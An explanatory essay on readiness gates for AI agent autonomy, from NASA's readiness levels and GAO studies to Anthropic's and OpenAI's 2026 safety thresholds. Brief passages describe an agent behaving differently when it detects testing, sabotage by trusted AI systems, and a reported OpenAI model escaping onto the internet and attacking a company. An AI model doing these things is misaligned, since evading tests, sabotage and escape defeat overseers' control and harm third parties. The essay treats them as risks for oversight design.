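# Readiness gates for AI agent autonomy and how they fail

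## What a readiness gate is and where the practice comes from

A readiness gate is a decision point that a system must pass, based on stated evidence, before it moves to the next stage of development or use. NASA and the US Department of Defense have developed the practice over five decades, mostly for hardware. Companies now face similar decisions about AI agents, which are AI systems that work through multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code repository or a payment system.

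Suppose a company's agent drafts changes to its production software, the code that customers are using. An engineer reads every draft and either applies it or sends it back. After some months of mostly good drafts, a manager proposes letting the agent apply its changes without approval. That would free the engineers for other work, but it would also remove the last person able to stop a bad change before it reaches customers. Whoever decides needs to know what evidence would justify approving the proposal.

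The manager is proposing a new autonomy level. An autonomy level is a defined set of actions an agent may take, along with the human approval or review that goes with them. At the current level, the agent drafts changes and an engineer approves them. At the proposed level, the agent would apply changes, and an engineer might review a sample each week. A level applies only within its operating limits, which are the tools, data, amounts of money, duration and kinds of action it covers. For example, the company could let the agent change the text and layout of web pages but keep it away from anything that handles payments. Moving an agent to a higher level is called a promotion, and moving it to a lower one is called a demotion.

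The decision authority is the person or body entitled to pass, hold or refuse a promotion at the gate. Here that might be the head of engineering. If nobody holds the role, the promotion happens when an engineer changes a permission setting.

Whoever decides also needs to know the system's critical elements, which are the parts that are new or used in a new way and on which the system's success or safety depends. The agent's judgement that a change is safe to apply is clearly one. The company's rollback tool, which restores the previous version of the software when errors rise, is another, though it is easier to miss. The tool may be ten years old, but using it to do part of a reviewer's job would be new.

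### From flight reviews to a nine-level scale

The practice grew out of the flight readiness review, the checks made before a launch. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the first step to 1969, when NASA was planning for the years after Apollo. The plans included space stations and a proposed "technology readiness review" to check whether anyone could build one yet. Stan Sadin, at NASA headquarters, came up with a readiness scale in 1974.

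NASA wanted a readiness scale because its missions kept failing to take up new technology from its research groups. When managers compared successful and failed transfers, they found that in the successful ones the research group had kept working on the technology until it was nearly fit for flight. A common scale would let both sides see how far a technology had come. Sadin and two colleagues published the scale in 1989 with seven levels, from basic principles to a system that had proved adequate in space.

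In their scheme, the level a component needed before it could join a mission depended on the type of component. Later users outside the space business mostly lost this feature. Electronic circuits could join at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while propulsion systems needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. The scale measured how much developers had demonstrated, and NASA decided separately how much was enough.

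John Mankins, also at NASA, added two levels in the late 1980s, and his 1995 white paper described all nine with examples and typical costs. These are the technology readiness levels (TRLs) in use today. The table describes them in plain words, and its right-hand column follows the software version in the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) because an agent is software.

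| TRL | What developers have shown | What this means for software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Research on algorithms and their mathematics |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Analysis using synthetic data |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Separate pieces running in a laboratory on partly representative data |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | A stand-alone prototype on a full-scale synthetic problem or fully representative data |
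| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | Realistic problems, with simulated links to existing systems |
| 6 | A prototype working in a relevant environment | Full-scale realistic problems, with partial integration into existing systems |
| 7 | A prototype working in the operational environment | Critical properties, including security, measured in operation |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by tests | Full integration, with tests of every function and no serious defect left open |
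| 9 | The finished system, proven in real missions | Successful operational experience, with support and defect-fixing in place |

The "relevant environment" at levels 5 and 6 means test conditions that reproduce the aspects of real use most likely to make the system fail. The Department of Defense warns that a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions do not meet the standard. For the coding agent, a relevant environment might be a private copy of the company's software, along with past changes that caused trouble. The operational environment would be the live system.

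The scale spread beyond NASA through a review of military spending. In 1999 the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the Defense Department could spend a larger weapons budget well. GAO applied NASA's scale to weapons programmes. According to Héder, it found that the department was accepting technologies as low as TRL 2, and it attributed most of the extra cost and delay to the gap between what programmes needed and what their technology could do. GAO recommended that the department accept nothing below TRL 7, and that it suspend a programme or switch to another technology if necessary. The department endorsed the levels in 2001 and issued a manual for assessing them in 2003.

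The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and the International Organization for Standardization published a version for space systems in 2013. From 2014, the European Union used the levels to set funding boundaries in its research programme, Horizon 2020, in fields as different as paper-based electronics and green transport. Héder criticizes the EU for adopting the levels, in most fields, without guidelines for assessing them, whereas NASA and the Defense Department had developed the two together. Héder predicted that this would lead to confusion and to abuse by applicants for funds.

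Written guidelines do not remove all the confusion. NASA surveyed its centres in 2012 and 2013, nearly forty years after Sadin's idea, and identified unclear definitions of the levels as the problem, according to a NASA presentation (2023). It published its best-practice guide in 2020–21. A company that writes "level 3 autonomy" into a policy without saying what evidence that level requires starts from a worse position than NASA did.

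### The five steps of an assessment

A technology readiness assessment (TRA) reviews evidence to assign readiness levels to a system's critical elements. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) is the standard account of how to run one, and it describes a five-step process. The agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, wrote the guide with the help of more than 180 experts.

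The first step is to prepare a plan and choose a team. The programme manager or the developer drafts the plan, which covers the purpose of the assessment, who will receive the report, and which definitions apply. A team of three to five specialists, normally from outside the programme, then reviews the draft and may revise it. GAO wants the team to agree at this stage on its standard of evidence, including how many tests are enough, whether the assessors must watch them or can rely on written records, and what happens if the experts disagree. In the company's case, this is when someone writes down how many of the agent's changes the team will examine and what would count as a bad one.

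In the second step, the team identifies the critical elements and records why it chose them and left others out. Listing too many draws effort away from the parts that most need work, while missing one can make the whole system fail. GAO gives the example of the Crusader, an artillery system that the US Army began developing in 1994. The Army failed to identify all of the system's critical technologies, and the Defense Department thought this was partly because some of them had long been familiar. The team also defines a relevant environment for each element, starting from the conditions of real use that put it at risk.

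In the assessment that follows, the team confirms that the definitions still fit, checks that the tests used an acceptable version of the technology in acceptable conditions, and gives each critical element a level. The team has to verify evidence before counting it, because otherwise any inflation (a rating higher than the evidence supports) carries over into the decision.

The fourth step is the report. Managers check it for factual accuracy and add a written response to the ratings. If they think a rating is wrong, the disagreement goes into the report, where the decision authority can read both sides.

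GAO treats using the findings as the last step of the assessment. The report should reach the decision authority before the gate. If an element is not ready, somebody must then consider another technology, draw up a plan to mature the current one, or revise the programme's estimates of risk, cost and schedule. For the company, the equivalent might be to keep human approval for one class of changes, or to repair the rollback tool and test again.

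GAO acknowledges that a TRA does not measure a project's risk or predict whether the project will meet its budget. A TRA's ratings also go out of date. They have no standard shelf life, but the experts GAO consulted estimated one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. GAO therefore recommends lighter assessments between gates, which a project's own staff may do, and keeps the full procedure with outside assessors for decisions that commit major resources.

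### Milestone B

In American defence the best-known of those decisions is Milestone B. A large weapons programme passes three main gates, Milestones A, B and C. The programme officially starts at Milestone B, when the department commits the money for full development, and Milestone C opens production. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) gives the expected levels as TRL 4 at Milestone A, TRL 6 at Milestone B and TRL 7 at Milestone C. MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025) also gives TRL 6 as the minimum for Milestone B, while GAO would prefer TRL 7 before product development begins. In practice, a programme should have a working prototype that has come through its hardest expected conditions, at least in simulation, before the department pays to develop the full system.

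The law is looser than the guidance, and Congress loosened it further in December 2024. Section 4252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs Milestone B for major programmes and does not specify a TRL. It used to require the decision authority to certify, based on an independent review, that the programme had demonstrated its technology in a relevant environment. The decision authority must now confirm only that it has considered fifteen factors, including demonstration in a relevant environment. The same amendment removed the provision for a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed although a programme does not meet a gate criterion. The version matters when citing Milestone B as a model for AI, because under the present text an official can consider a missing demonstration and still approve the programme.

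Two other parts of the section suit AI agents rather well. The decision authority must sign a written record of the decision and keep records of its basis. If the programme later changes in a way that alters that basis, the programme manager must report the change immediately, and the decision authority may then rescind the approval.

### How an autonomy gate differs

The company could borrow the five steps almost unchanged. The scale is harder to borrow because TRLs rate the maturity of components, which Olechowski and colleagues describe as the prevailing understanding at NASA and among other users. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix of engineering guidance, a whole system rates no higher than its lowest-rated element, and lower if nobody has run the elements together.

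At an autonomy gate, the company grants authority, and the same software can merit it for one action but not another. An agent with months of live use as a drafting tool has no record of applying its own changes. NASA faces a comparable problem with heritage systems, its term for proven equipment that engineers move into a new design. If the architecture and the environment have both changed, the equipment's rating drops to TRL 5, at least at first, even if it had reached TRL 9. Further analysis may bring it back up to 6 or 7. It would be sensible to treat an agent's record at one autonomy level the same way when considering the agent for the next.

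The arrangement the company is judging also includes people. Weekly review of a sample is of little use if the reviewer has no time to read it. TRLs were not meant to cover the human side of a system, and the Department of Defense had no measure for it until it announced a separate scale in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

Agents also change faster than hardware. A helicopter rotor that passed its tests in March is the same rotor in June, but by then an agent may have a new underlying model, new instructions and access to two more tools. Its supplier may have made some of those changes without the company asking. Software can also become less ready without changing at all. Héder gives the example of SHA-1, a method of producing digital fingerprints of messages. When it was new, forging a message to match a fingerprint was practically impossible even for a rich state.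 By 2015 the computing power to do it cost around $100,000. Héder concludes that a TRL for information technology means almost nothing unless it comes with an environment and a date. A readiness rating for an agent needs to specify at least the model, its instructions and tools, its operating limits and the date.

An agent also acts by itself, which makes it hard to say what the tests should cover. The Department of Defense accepts two ways of showing that a technology works in a relevant environment. Developers can test it across the full range of intended uses, or they can test the important uses and extend the results to the rest by accepted methods of analysis. Engineers can often use the second method for an engine or an airframe because they can extrapolate from well-tested physics. Nobody has an equally reliable theory for predicting how an agent will handle a new kind of request,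 and an agent that chooses its own steps will meet such requests. This is consistent with Héder's observation that the scale works better in more physical fields.

The last difference has no real counterpart in the NASA tradition. An AI agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does on live work. Tests of a rocket engine may use unrealistic conditions, or ones its developers chose because they were favorable, but the engine cannot detect the test. If an agent does behave differently under test, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error, and the decision authority will need some evidence from the agent's ordinary work.

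## Whether readiness gates improve outcomes

The case for readiness gates assumes that projects turn out better when they start with mature technology, and that a gate makes projects wait until their technology is mature. The company with the coding agent needs both claims to be true, because maturity could matter a great deal even if the gate did nothing to increase it. Studies of American weapons programmes support the claim about maturity fairly well but the claim about gates rather poorly.

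### GAO's 1999 study

Much of the argument goes back to GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), which recommended using TRLs or a similar measure across the Defense Department. It covers 23 technologies, four of them from Ford and Hughes, two of the six companies GAO visited because they were known for developing advanced products quickly. The other 19 came from five weapons programmes, which GAO picked so that some had run into trouble and some had not. GAO asked the managers of each technology what TRL it had reached when it was added to the product.

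| Product | TRL of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (Army) | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | 8 | None | None |

The Army wanted the submunition to find tanks by their sound. When the programme began, the sound sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army took more than six years to build a prototype.

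These differences are large, but they come from only four products. Three of the weapons programmes were too young to have results, and Ford had decided against using one of its technologies. The managers also rated the technologies after they knew how the projects had gone. A manager whose programme had doubled in cost might well remember the technology as cruder than it had seemed at the time.

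The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Both successes in the table come from companies that GAO selected because they were successful, and both failures come from the Army. Ford and the Army differ in much more than the maturity of their technology. GAO notes that the Comanche's costs grew for many reasons, including changes to the programme's scope, funding and pace.

A comparison within the Comanche programme avoids some of this. The engine and rotor started at TRL 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The avionics and infrared sensor started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had passed TRL 5. All four technologies had the same customer and belonged to the same programme, so this is better evidence than the contrast with Jaguar, though the ratings were still retrospective.

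### Larger samples

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) gives averages for many more programmes. GAO counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies had reached TRL 7 when development began. It accepted TRL 6 for satellites because testing them in space beforehand is difficult. In the mature programmes, development costs rose by an average of 2.6% over the first full estimate, and the average delay was less than a month. In the others, costs rose by an average of 32.3%, and the average delay was more than 20 months. Programmes that met at least the Defense Department's lower standard, TRL 6, averaged 8.4% cost growth.

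GAO had ratings at the start of development for only 37 of the 62 programmes in its report, though Olechowski and colleagues describe this as a study of all 62. Of those 37, 16% were mature, so the 2.6% figure is based on about six programmes. In most cases GAO did not check the ratings that the programme offices supplied.

The averages also give more weight to expensive programmes. In a simple average, development costs still rose much less in the mature group (7%) than in the other (56%), but most of the difference in cost per unit disappears. Cost per unit rose by 21% in the mature group and 31% in the other, compared with less than 1% and 30% in the weighted average.

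A year earlier, GAO had reported a similar difference in development costs, 4.8% against 34.9%, among 52 programmes. Weapons programmes often run for more than a decade, so the two sets must overlap, and the earlier figures add little independent evidence.

One of the promising cases from 1999, the Marine Corps' amphibious assault vehicle, also did worse later. It was then within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates, and GAO treated it as an example of good practice. By 2007, GAO reported that the unit cost of the vehicle, now called the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, had risen by about a third. The vehicle had mature technology and a stable design, but tests before production revealed reliability failures that forced a delay.

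Olechowski and colleagues also cite a study of 37 weapon systems in which technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. In the dissertation behind that study, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System …*, Katz found that meeting GAO's standard for technology maturity affected schedules but not costs. He found no evidence that meeting the Defense Department's own guidance affected either. Design maturity, which GAO measures by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was associated with smaller changes in both cost and schedule.

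An earlier analysis, *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012), was more favourable to technology maturity, finding that it was linked to growth in unit cost as well as to delay. The researchers randomly selected 32 systems, balanced across the armed services, from 54 with enough data in GAO's reports. Random selection is better than picking known successes and failures, but they had already dropped systems with less than three years of data, which would exclude any that the department cancelled early.

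### Other explanations for the pattern

Part of the link between low starting maturity and later trouble follows from how the scale works. A project that starts at TRL 3 has six levels left to climb, compared with two for a project that starts at TRL 7, and something can go wrong at each level. Kenley and El-Khoury (2012), in *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, treat this as too obvious to dispute. They also point out that TRL data are scarce and skewed, so medians would be safer than the averages GAO uses.

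Whether a project shows a delay also depends on when counting starts. GAO recorded no schedule slip for Hughes's satellite or Ford's voice controls because it counted from the start of product development. Before that, Hughes had put off developing its satellite for more than ten years while its solar cells matured, and Ford had worked on voice controls for about as long. GAO makes a sound argument that waiting costs much less at that stage, because it involves a small team in a laboratory instead of a large engineering force. Industry experts estimated to GAO that solving a problem before product development costs a tenth as much as solving it afterwards.

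Optimism could produce the same pattern. Cost growth measures how far a project exceeds its own estimate, so a low estimate makes it larger. According to GAO, defence managers' main incentive was to keep their programmes funded, which encouraged them to underestimate costs, set optimistic schedules and hold back bad news. Managers under that pressure are also more likely to accept immature technology. GAO listed higher cost estimates as one way to deal with the problem, which would reduce measured cost growth without making any technology more mature.

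The claim about maturity probably holds despite all this. The Comanche comparison supports it, and unfinished technology is an obvious source of delay. The size of the effect is much less certain, and a company should not expect a gate to cut its overruns from 32% to 3%.

### Whether a gate makes technology mature

Ford provides the best example of a gate that worked. All its new technologies went through the same process, and product managers could refuse any that fell short. The Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system that had reached TRL 8 because it missed its cost target. Similarly, when a new weapons-ejection system for the Navy's Virginia-class submarine failed to mature as expected, managers used an existing one. In both cases, managers could reject the new technology, and the product could go ahead without it.

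The Defense Department's wider experience was much worse. It wrote GAO's approach into its acquisition policy in May 2003, but at least seven programmes entered development between April 2005 and early 2007 with technology that GAO considered immature. GAO blamed a lack of controls to enforce the policy. None of the 72 programmes that GAO (2008) assessed the next year had met its standards for technology, design and production at the points where it wanted them met. The written requirement was clearly not enough, though there is no comparison group to show whether the results would have been even worse without it.

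The Army's Future Combat Systems programme continued for years without meeting the requirement. The Army planned to build a lighter, more mobile force around 14 weapon systems linked by an information network. In 2006 GAO found that none of the programme's 49 critical technologies had reached the level that Defense Department policy recommended for starting a programme. By 2008 the Army had spent $12 billion and used half the development schedule and budget, but 42 of the 44 technologies then considered critical were still immature. In 2009 GAO found that some still fell short of the minimum acceptable level, and the programme ended in 2011.

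GAO presents the Army programme as a warning about immature technology, but it also blames the acquisition strategy, the programme's cost and weak oversight. The case is mixed evidence for readiness gates. Enforcing a gate might have saved billions of dollars, but the department already had a maturity policy and the programme went ahead anyway.

A lack of funding helps explain why. In 1999 GAO found that the department's research organizations usually had funds to take technology only as far as TRL 5. Managers often had to start a weapons programme to get the money for further work, so a gate at TRL 6 or 7 required evidence before there was money to produce it. A company could make the same mistake with its agent by demanding six months of test results without allowing time to run the tests.

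In *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*, Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011) surveyed 223 engineers, managers and executives from defence programmes. Holding a formal technology readiness assessment (TRA) did not significantly predict the quality of a system or the performance of its programme, but some of the engineering activities that a TRA calls for were strongly correlated with both. In a dissertation of the same title, Azizian infers that formal assessments may add little if a programme does this engineering properly.

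This result deserves weight, but it does not prove that assessments are useless. By then the department required them on all its acquisition programmes, so holding one may not have distinguished good programmes from bad ones. The survey also relied on people's accounts of their own programmes, and someone who thinks well of a programme may rate both its engineering and its results highly. Most importantly, a gate is meant to refuse programmes or hold them back, and Azizian and colleagues tested only whether programmes held an assessment, not whether anyone used it for that purpose.

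The company might be able to skip the formal review and improve its tests and rollback tool instead if the engineers also make the decision and have no reason to hurry. Otherwise, the decision authority still needs a way to find out whether the engineering was done well.

### What a gate costs

The most obvious drawback of readiness gates is delay. A ten-year wait was acceptable for a satellite's solar cells, but it is too long for most products. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed a product design lead at Google whose hardware schedule did not match the pace of technology development. In consumer electronics, a new product often comes out within 12 months of the last, while the technology for it can take two or three years to develop. The Defense Department itself now has a rapid pathway that aims to prototype or field equipment within five years. The problem is worse for AI agents, because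 the company may replace the underlying model before a long assessment is finished.

Delay also means going without the new system's benefits. Suppose the coding agent drafts 500 changes a month and an engineer spends 12 minutes reviewing each one. Keeping human approval for another three months would take 300 hours of review. Suppose also that a serious mistake that review would have caught takes 400 hours to fix. If the agent makes one such mistake in every 1,000 changes, three months without review would lead to about 600 hours of repair work, so waiting is worthwhile. At one in 5,000, the repair work would take about 120 hours, so waiting wastes time. The break-even rate is one mistake in every 2,000 changes.

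The main reason to gather evidence before deciding is that the company does not know the real rate. But the evidence is worth collecting only if some possible result would change the decision. If the manager will promote the agent whatever the tests show, the only benefit of the three months is the temporary protection of human review. The calculation also leaves out harm to customers, which could easily matter more than engineers' time.

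Readiness assessments can also involve a lot of paperwork. A consultant in the oil and gas industry told Olechowski and colleagues that operators there rate every nut and bolt in a spreadsheet. One project at BP had more than 500 component ratings. An engineer at the aircraft maker Bombardier said of the company's lists of ratings that "we … pretty much use them listlessly." GAO acknowledges that some agencies have reduced their use of assessments or questioned their value. Some experts it consulted also worried that applying the full procedure to frequent checks would discourage managers from doing the checks at all.

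The company can avoid much of this paperwork by limiting the assessment to critical elements and using the lighter checks that GAO recommends between major decisions. It can also use records that engineers already keep, such as test results and the reasons they rejected drafts. A gate that creates a lot of new paperwork may be assessing too many things.

The hardest objection is that some evidence comes only from use. The Marine Corps' vehicle had mature technology, but its reliability problems appeared only when testers worked with something close to the finished product. Similarly, the coding agent has no record of working without a reviewer, so it can never pass a gate that requires such a record before any promotion.

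The usual answer is to promote the agent in small steps. The company could first let it change the text of web pages, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and use the results to decide whether to let it change more important code. This limits the harm done while the company learns what the agent can do, but some customers will still see the mistakes. It also works badly for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment. GAO set a useful precedent with satellites when it accepted a lower level of demonstration where a realistic test was impractical, and said so openly.

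### Measuring the effect on AI agents

None of the defence studies above included AI agents, so their percentages should not go into a business case for an agent gate. A company with many agents or code repositories could produce better evidence than GAO had, because it can run an experiment.

For example, a company could randomly assign half of 40 similar repositories to a gate. There, the agent would start applying its own changes only after meeting written criteria. In the other half, it would start on a fixed date. Random assignment deals with the selection problem that weakens GAO's comparison of Ford and the Army. If assessors record their ratings before anyone sees the results, hindsight cannot affect the ratings. The company should exclude any repository where a mistake could do serious harm, and keep the rollback tool available in both groups.

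It should count results in all 40 from the same day, including reviewers' hours, time spent waiting at the gate and harm from bad changes. Otherwise the gated group will look better simply because its difficult months came before counting began, as with the Hughes satellite. It should also install any new model in both groups at the same time. If every agent in the gated group passes by the fixed date, the gate has not delayed any of them, and any difference in results must have another cause.

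An ordinary staged rollout is weaker evidence because companies sensibly begin with their easiest repositories, where a low failure rate may reflect the easy work more than the gate. A company can reduce this problem by randomly choosing which of several similar repositories goes first at each stage.

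## How AI developers and their customers gate autonomy now

Two kinds of gate for AI systems are easy to confuse. Model developers run capability gates, which concern what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own initiative, such as help someone build a biological weapon. An authority gate concerns what a particular agent may do in a particular job, for example whether a coding agent may apply its own changes. Customers who deploy agents are mostly responsible for these, although developers also need them for the agents they use in-house.

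*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues for treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has a lot. A developer's assurance that a model is safe to release is therefore of very little help to the coding company in deciding whether an engineer must still approve the agent's changes.

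Raters also face different pressures at the two kinds of gate. At an authority gate, as in a weapons programme, a project moves forward when tests show that the system performs well, so an optimist will rate it too high. At a capability gate, a developer may face extra work or delay when tests show that a model is highly capable, so raters are tempted to rate it too low. A half-hearted test is enough to produce a low rating.

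### What the frontier frameworks require

The main capability gates are the developers' own safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind has one, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's are currently more instructive because in 2026 Anthropic said it had met one of its most serious thresholds, and OpenAI said it could not rule out having done the same.

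Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because the definition includes access, a developer could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions, without making it more capable.

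The fourth threshold is for automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without much help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

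Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold gain, so a year at twice the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that. The threshold also excludes the case where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

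The policy does not tie this threshold to a fixed set of tests. Instead, every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that argues how dangerous its models are with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about sabotage on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It lists code review among the controls meant to block harmful actions by models used inside Anthropic, and the coding company is considering dropping a very similar control.

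Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

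Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after executives have decided. GAO, by contrast, wants an assessment to reach the decision authority before the gate. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

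Crossing the automated-research threshold does not stop anything by itself. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that each developer be able to argue convincingly that even the employees with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

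Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its main competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Crossing the current threshold therefore serves more as a warning than as a requirement to pause. The first version of the policy was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

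OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closer to a conventional gate. It sets High and Critical thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

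OpenAI's framework is weakest at its top level, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to capabilities at that level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint and criticizes the lack of outside testing. For GPT-5.5, outside organizations evaluated biological and cyber capabilities, but none evaluated self-improvement. Without a defined response or an outside evaluator, OpenAI itself has to decide whether it has crossed the line and how to respond if it has.

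| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers related to autonomy | Potential for catastrophic sabotage by trusted systems; AI that could replace research staff or double the pace of progress | High or Critical capability for AI self-improvement |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of significantly more capable models | Capability tests and expert assessments |
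| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards |
| What must follow | Planned work on security, logging and alignment; delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Outside review | Compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and for some redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold | None of self-improvement for GPT-5.5 |

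### How the thresholds worked in 2026

Anthropic had trouble assessing its AI research threshold well before reaching it. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." In its August Risk Report, it estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

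METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw a private version of that report along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the report's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. In early November, after reading METR's published findings,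 Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by then. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

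A technology readiness assessment would not count expected performance, because developers tend to be optimistic. At a capability gate, however, counting it is the cautious choice, because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them has happened.

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. In its filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

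The determination had few visible consequences at first. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and some of its planned responses were already under way. It had launched its security research projects by April, and it completed its improved internal testing of safeguards on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). METR was also already reviewing parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, though not always on the policy's terms for compulsory reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

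OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a poor guide in an emergency because experts can read it in such different ways. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Wildeford said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The threshold could also be read as requiring a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

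OpenAI had rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but for a newer model it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments. This is a better standard than waiting for proof, because the developer has to act while still unsure. But it works only if the developer has decided beforehand what to do, and critics had already found that the framework didn't specify this.

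### Staged release

A developer can also control a dangerous capability by limiting who has access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Those organizations could use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

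On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The main change since April was in these safeguards, as Anthropic had not found such models less capable than it first thought. The case for general release therefore depended on how reliably the safeguards caught dangerous requests.

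To find out whether safeguards work, somebody has to try to get past them; measuring the model's hacking ability is not enough. Anthropic has built an automated system that does this for its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who earned rewards for finding weaknesses between April and September 2026, and judged that the system had met its goal of doing at least as well as all the outsiders combined. This is a useful precedent for an authority gate because it tests the control as well as the model. The coding company could similarly plant faulty changes and count how many its reviewers and rollback tool catch.

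Anthropic could still hold back later models after an earlier one had passed the gate. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks it should.

Each stage of a staged release lets more people use a model. This resembles promotion in small steps, but it does not determine what those people's agents may do. An organization with early access to Mythos Preview still had to choose whether to let the model repair flaws in its software or only report them.

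### Permissions inside products

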